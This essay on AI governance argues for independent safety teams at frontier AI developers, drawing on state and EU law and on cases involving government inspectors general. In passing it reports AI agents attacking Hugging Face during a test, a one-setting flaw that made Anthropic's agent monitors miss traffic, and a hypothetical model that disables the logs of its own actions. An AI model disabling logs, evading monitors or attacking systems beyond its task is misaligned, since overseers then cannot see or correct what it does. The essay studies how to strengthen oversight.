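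The internal teams' knowledge is likely to matter in California's case, because a written warning from an employee is good evidence that a company could foresee the harm. The case may therefore reveal documents that OpenAI has not published. It may also make companies wary of letting their safety staff put warnings in writing, much as the Operation Fast and Furious dispute gave agencies a reason to tell their inspectors general less.

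### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law aimed at the internal safety practices of the largest AI developers. New York's RAISE Act originally banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments replaced the ban with disclosure rules similar to California's, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

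| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal roles | Developer must publish its governance practices and follow them | Much the same | Separate people for owning, monitoring, overseeing and auditing risks |
| Resources | No minimum | No minimum | Enough staff, money, information and computing power |
| Reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
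| Staff who complain | Protection from retaliation, anonymous internal channel | Nothing specific; general labor law applies | No retaliation, yearly reminder of their rights |

Only the EU code addresses independence directly. It asks a developer to make one senior executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, and that executive may not also run research or product development. The code does not stop the chief executive from dismissing that person. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the California law and the EU code. The framework assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, although the researchers who run the tests are in San Francisco.

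SB 53 mostly holds developers to their own published promises, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did this by making its *Frontier Governance Framework* narrower than its *Preparedness Framework*. For example, the newer framework says OpenAI "may" seek outside opinions, while the older one commits it to outside testing when a release warrants it and testers are available. The comparison is a little harsh, since the newer framework refers readers to the older one for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. But it is unclear whether California could penalize OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the older document.

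The California law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test designed to provoke hacking, so lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI had to report it. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, but the public does not normally see those summaries.

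SB 53's protection for staff is more practical. A large developer must let covered employees report a serious danger anonymously, update them monthly on its response, and inform its directors of such reports at least once a quarter, so a concern can reach the board without a manager's support. These employees can also report directly to the attorney general. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another job who came across the agents' message board in May might have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

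## What the record implies for the design of AI safety teams

A company that wants a strong safety team can promise by contract not to dismiss the team's head without an outsider's consent. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress perhaps cannot give the head of a watchdog office similar protection. But a company can take back its promises more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Anthropic, for example, dropped a commitment from its safety policy in February 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the most advanced AI, warns that even a contract with an outsider "binds least when it matters most". A developer that faces a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country.

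Safety staff also tend to judge their own work or that of close colleagues, whereas inspectors general had no part in building STELLARWIND or Trailblazer. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often test it during training. They want to release the model quickly, so they may unknowingly play down a worrying result.

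AI safety teams also face more technical questions. Justice Department lawyers could compare an FBI search with a legal standard. A safety team may have to predict from a few hundred test runs what a model will do in millions of uses, and competent people can disagree about the prediction. An executive who overrules the team can call the dispute a scientific disagreement, sometimes correctly.

Most people a dangerous model could harm have no vote in the company. Foreigners targeted under Section 702 and the migrants Frontex interviewed had no vote either, but Americans whose phone records the NSA collected could at least vote for Congress. No legislature funds a developer's safety team or receives its reports by default. State laws have narrowed this gap a little. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, counts three states with laws on developers' safety frameworks. Illinois also makes large developers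 hire an outside auditor every year (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). These duties fall on the company, so management mostly decides what the state receives, whereas an inspector general's report reaches Congress in the inspector general's own words.

The cases are therefore most useful for seeing how a particular rule fails when the people under review want to get around it.

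### Appointment and dismissal

Travis LeBlanc's victory in court did not get the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board working again. A developer could protect its head of safety before a dispute arises by copying the EU's rule for data protection officers. Outside directors would appoint the head, who could be dismissed only with the consent of those directors or a regulator.

The charter should also cover vacancies, since PCLOB cannot act when too many of its seats are empty. If a head of safety leaves, the power to approve releases could pass to the outside directors, so that a vacancy does not count as approval.

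Such a rule makes it harder to remove a bad head of safety. Chief executives would add that they are responsible for the company's safety and cannot ensure it through someone they distrust. This objection is fair, but a 30-day limit on the outsider's decision would partly address it, and the chief executive would still choose most of the other safety staff.

### Computing power as a share or an amount

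A safety team can lose capacity even without layoffs like CRCL's, because it needs computing power as well as people, and a fixed amount of computing power becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If a developer has 100 units of computing power, gives its safety team 10, and then triples its total each year without giving the team more, the team's share falls from 10% to about 1% in two years.

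| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Team with a fixed amount | 10 (10%) | 10 (3.3%) | 10 (1.1%) |
| Team with a fixed share | 10 (10%) | 30 (10%) | 90 (10%) |

Tripling may be a cautious assumption. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of four to five times a year in the computing power used for training. If a company's total grew that fast, the fixed amount's share of it would fall to between 0.4% and 0.6% in two years. OpenAI's 20% pledge to its Superalignment team was in effect a fixed amount too.

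Developers would object that a fixed share is arbitrary. If the team can test a model thoroughly with 30 units, giving it 90 needlessly takes 60 away from research and products. A share does suit monitoring, which grows with the activity it covers. Testing before release may grow more slowly, so an amount that the board resets each year could be enough.

The team also needs a way to say that its budget is too small, as an inspector general can. Letting the head of safety send the board an unedited request would cost the company almost nothing.

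### Access to models, logs and training plans

When DHS agencies gave Joseph Cuffari's auditors database extracts, the auditors could not tell what was missing. A test at Anthropic in March 2026 shows how the same problem could arise at an AI developer. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR employee spent three weeks inside the company probing the systems that monitor its AI agents. Changing a single setting made the monitors misclassify an agent's traffic and miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A file of monitored traffic would probably not have revealed the flaw, because the missed traffic would not have been in the file.

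A safety team needs to see training plans as well as logs. Without the plans, it could miss a whole project, as the NSA's inspector general at first missed STELLARWIND.

The main drawback of standing access is the security risk. Each person who has it could leak a training method or lose a password that exposes the model. Research managers might also complain of "fishing expeditions", as DHS's general counsel did. The security objection is weaker for employees, whom the company has already vetted, than for outsiders. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give outside evaluators the same access as staff who do similar work, on company-managed devices, and state a reason for each refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's November agreements with four research groups fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

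Restricting access has a drawback too. Gomez and colleagues point out that auditors who see only written procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works.

### When a review starts

Formal review came too late for both the ADVISE pilots and the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught that attack.

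Companies also use models internally before they release them. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains, the law gives developers little reason to review models at this stage because most legal duties begin with outside release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before that use becomes broad, rather than afterward.

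A charter could require a review before a large training run, before first internal use, and whenever agents get new tools or permissions. Someone still has to report these events, and the ADVISE managers did not do so reliably. Software could do some of this work. For example, the system that schedules computing jobs could block any training run above a certain size until the safety team has opened a review.

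More reviews slow research. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases come about 110 days apart and that a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, so auditing every release would take up 38% to 51% of the time between releases. Researchers would complain of "audit fatigue", as FBI staff did. A short first check would save time, but it needs questions from the safety team and some spot checks to work better than DHS's privacy questionnaire.

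### Required sign-off

A developer can enforce a sign-off better than DHS did with ADVISE and Mobile Fortify, because it controls the machines. Its release system could require a digital key that only the safety team holds, so that anyone who skipped the team would have to do it deliberately and would leave a trace.

At Frontex, Nayra Perez signed off on transfers to Europol, which gave her control over them but also a share of the responsibility. A safety team that has approved a model has a similar reason to defend it later, so somebody else should investigate if the model causes harm.

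Developers' strongest objection is that a rival may release an equally dangerous model while they wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and suggest that binding stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of developers have signed up. That protects the first company to sign, but it could postpone the stops indefinitely.

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The group would then have the final word on close technical calls, but the same leaders appoint its members, so the change would achieve little unless someone else chose them. A company could instead keep the override and make leaders more reluctant to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues are right that an untested power to stop is "a claim, not a fact", so the company should also rehearse a stop before it needs one.

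### Written answers and outside recipients

Frontex left about half of Perez's recommendations unanswered. A safety team's charter can prevent that by requiring a named executive to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons. The six months that federal agencies get to respond would be far too long for a company that releases several models a year, and two weeks seems more reasonable.

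A written answer does not compel anyone to agree, as the NSA's reply to the Trailblazer audit showed. Company lawyers would also object that every written rejection is potential evidence in a lawsuit. They have a point. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. But a company with no written answers will find it hard to prove that it took a warning seriously and had good reasons to go ahead.

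To avoid the fate of the Trailblazer audit, an AI safety team's findings need to reach someone outside management who can act on them. The team could follow the order that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators, going first to a senior executive, then to outside directors, and in serious unresolved cases to a government body. Each recipient has to be able to understand the findings and respond in time. A committee of directors that meets quarterly is little use for a release three weeks away, and a state attorney general's office may have nobody who can interpret the test results.

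Developers would say that voluntary reporting puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because reporting faults invites lawsuits and bad press that silent competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A law that covers every large developer would remove most of it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes such a law, under which developers would publish regular risk reports and an independent evaluator would publish reviews of them.

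### An invented example: a fault three weeks before release

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Its safety team finds that in 6 of 400 long programming tasks, the model switched off the logs of its actions and then finished the task normally. Retraining and retesting would take six weeks. The head of product believes the team's test setup caused this behavior.

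**If the team can only give advice**, it sends a memo on day 2. The product staff dispute it, and each round of argument takes several days, but the release date stays the same. On day 18 the chief executive reads a summary that the product staff wrote. The company adds a filter that blocks the commands the model used in those six runs, and releases the model on day 21. There would have been no filter without the memo, but the chief executive never had to answer the team's own account of the problem, and people outside the company will probably learn of it only if something goes wrong.

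**Required sign-off.** The head of safety refuses to sign on day 2. Delay now works in the team's favor, so the product staff have to bring it better evidence or a compromise. They offer to release a version on day 21 that cannot run long tasks unattended, and to add that feature after retraining. The head of safety is willing to accept, but this charter lets the chief executive override a refusal with a signed order that stays in the company's files. A rival's release is expected soon, so the chief executive signs an order on day 15 and the full model goes out on time. The order records who made the decision and why, but only insiders can read it.

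**Required sign-off, with overrides reported outside.** The company must send any override, along with the team's reasons, to its outside directors and a regulator at least five days before release. The chief executive could still sign the order on day 15. The technical evidence is the same as under the previous charter, but the limited version now looks more attractive because overriding the team means telling a regulator about a model that turns off its own logs. If the chief executive signs anyway, the directors and the regulator have a few days to ask questions, and to stop the release if they have that power.

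The chief executive could still avoid the reporting duty by pressing the head of safety to sign, so that there is no override to report, or by calling the release a "preview" that the charter does not cover. DHS never triggered its own duty to explain itself to Congress, because it denied records to Cuffari's staff without formally blocking a review. To close these gaps, the company would also have to report when it replaces the head of safety, when the head of safety withdraws a refusal to sign, and when it reclassifies a release.

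The team might also be wrong. If the six runs did result from a flaw in the tests, the limited release cost the company six weeks of sales on its best feature. An executive who overrode the team would have made the right decision but looked reckless to a regulator.

### What researchers have proposed

The proposal closest to an inspector general is an internal audit team. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a model common in banking. Researchers and product managers form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance staff form the second line and advise and challenge the first. Internal auditors form the third line, check the other two, and report directly to the board. A safety team that builds safeguards and also reviews models does some first-line and some second-line work, so under this framework the auditors would examine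 the safety team too.

The government record supports much of this. Schuett relays the criticism that second-line staff may not realize they see only what the first line chooses to show them, as happened to the DHS Privacy Office with ADVISE. In the 2023 article, Schuett adds that senior managers can capture auditors informally, and that few people know both auditing and AI. The cases give less reason for confidence in the board as the main recipient of reports. A board that shares management's view can read an accurate report and do nothing, much as the NSA's director did with the Trailblazer audit. Schuett expects regulation will eventually be necessary as well.

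There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality studies of the whole model. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. One study, which surveyed 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. Their perceptions may differ from the actual change in risk.

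Few developers describe an internal audit function. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers, and seven got 0% for internal audit. Some may have auditors their frameworks do not mention. Gomez and colleagues suggest a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists, so that the most sensitive material can stay with employees. They also warn against auditing only committees and procedures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but had left known security flaws unpatched.

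*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders should check whether a developer follows its own framework. It treats whether the framework is good enough as a separate question. Schlanger criticized the NSA for neglecting much the same distinction. A developer could pass a compliance review every year with a framework that permits too much.

Other proposals go further than most of the government offices did. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a board that would make the final decision on a developer's internal use of its models. Its members could be independent experts or, for very capable systems, government officials. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government-led project to build AI with broadly human-level abilities. If the project were a defense contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could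 oversee it, or Congress could create a special inspector general, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Thomas Drake's experience with the Pentagon inspector general's office is a reason for caution about giving that office the role.

Developers have started letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Paying them is harder to arrange. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic is paying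 Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would add the missing power by placing a supervisor inside each developer who could halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. An independent body would pay the supervisor from a fund to which all the developers contribute, and the developer could not dismiss the supervisor. Every override would become public, with a name and a reason. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. The supervisor's role would resemble the surveillance court's in the FBI case more than any inspector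 general's, and the design depends on a supervisor who is willing to act. They cite Credit Suisse as an example of the danger. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank and raised concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.
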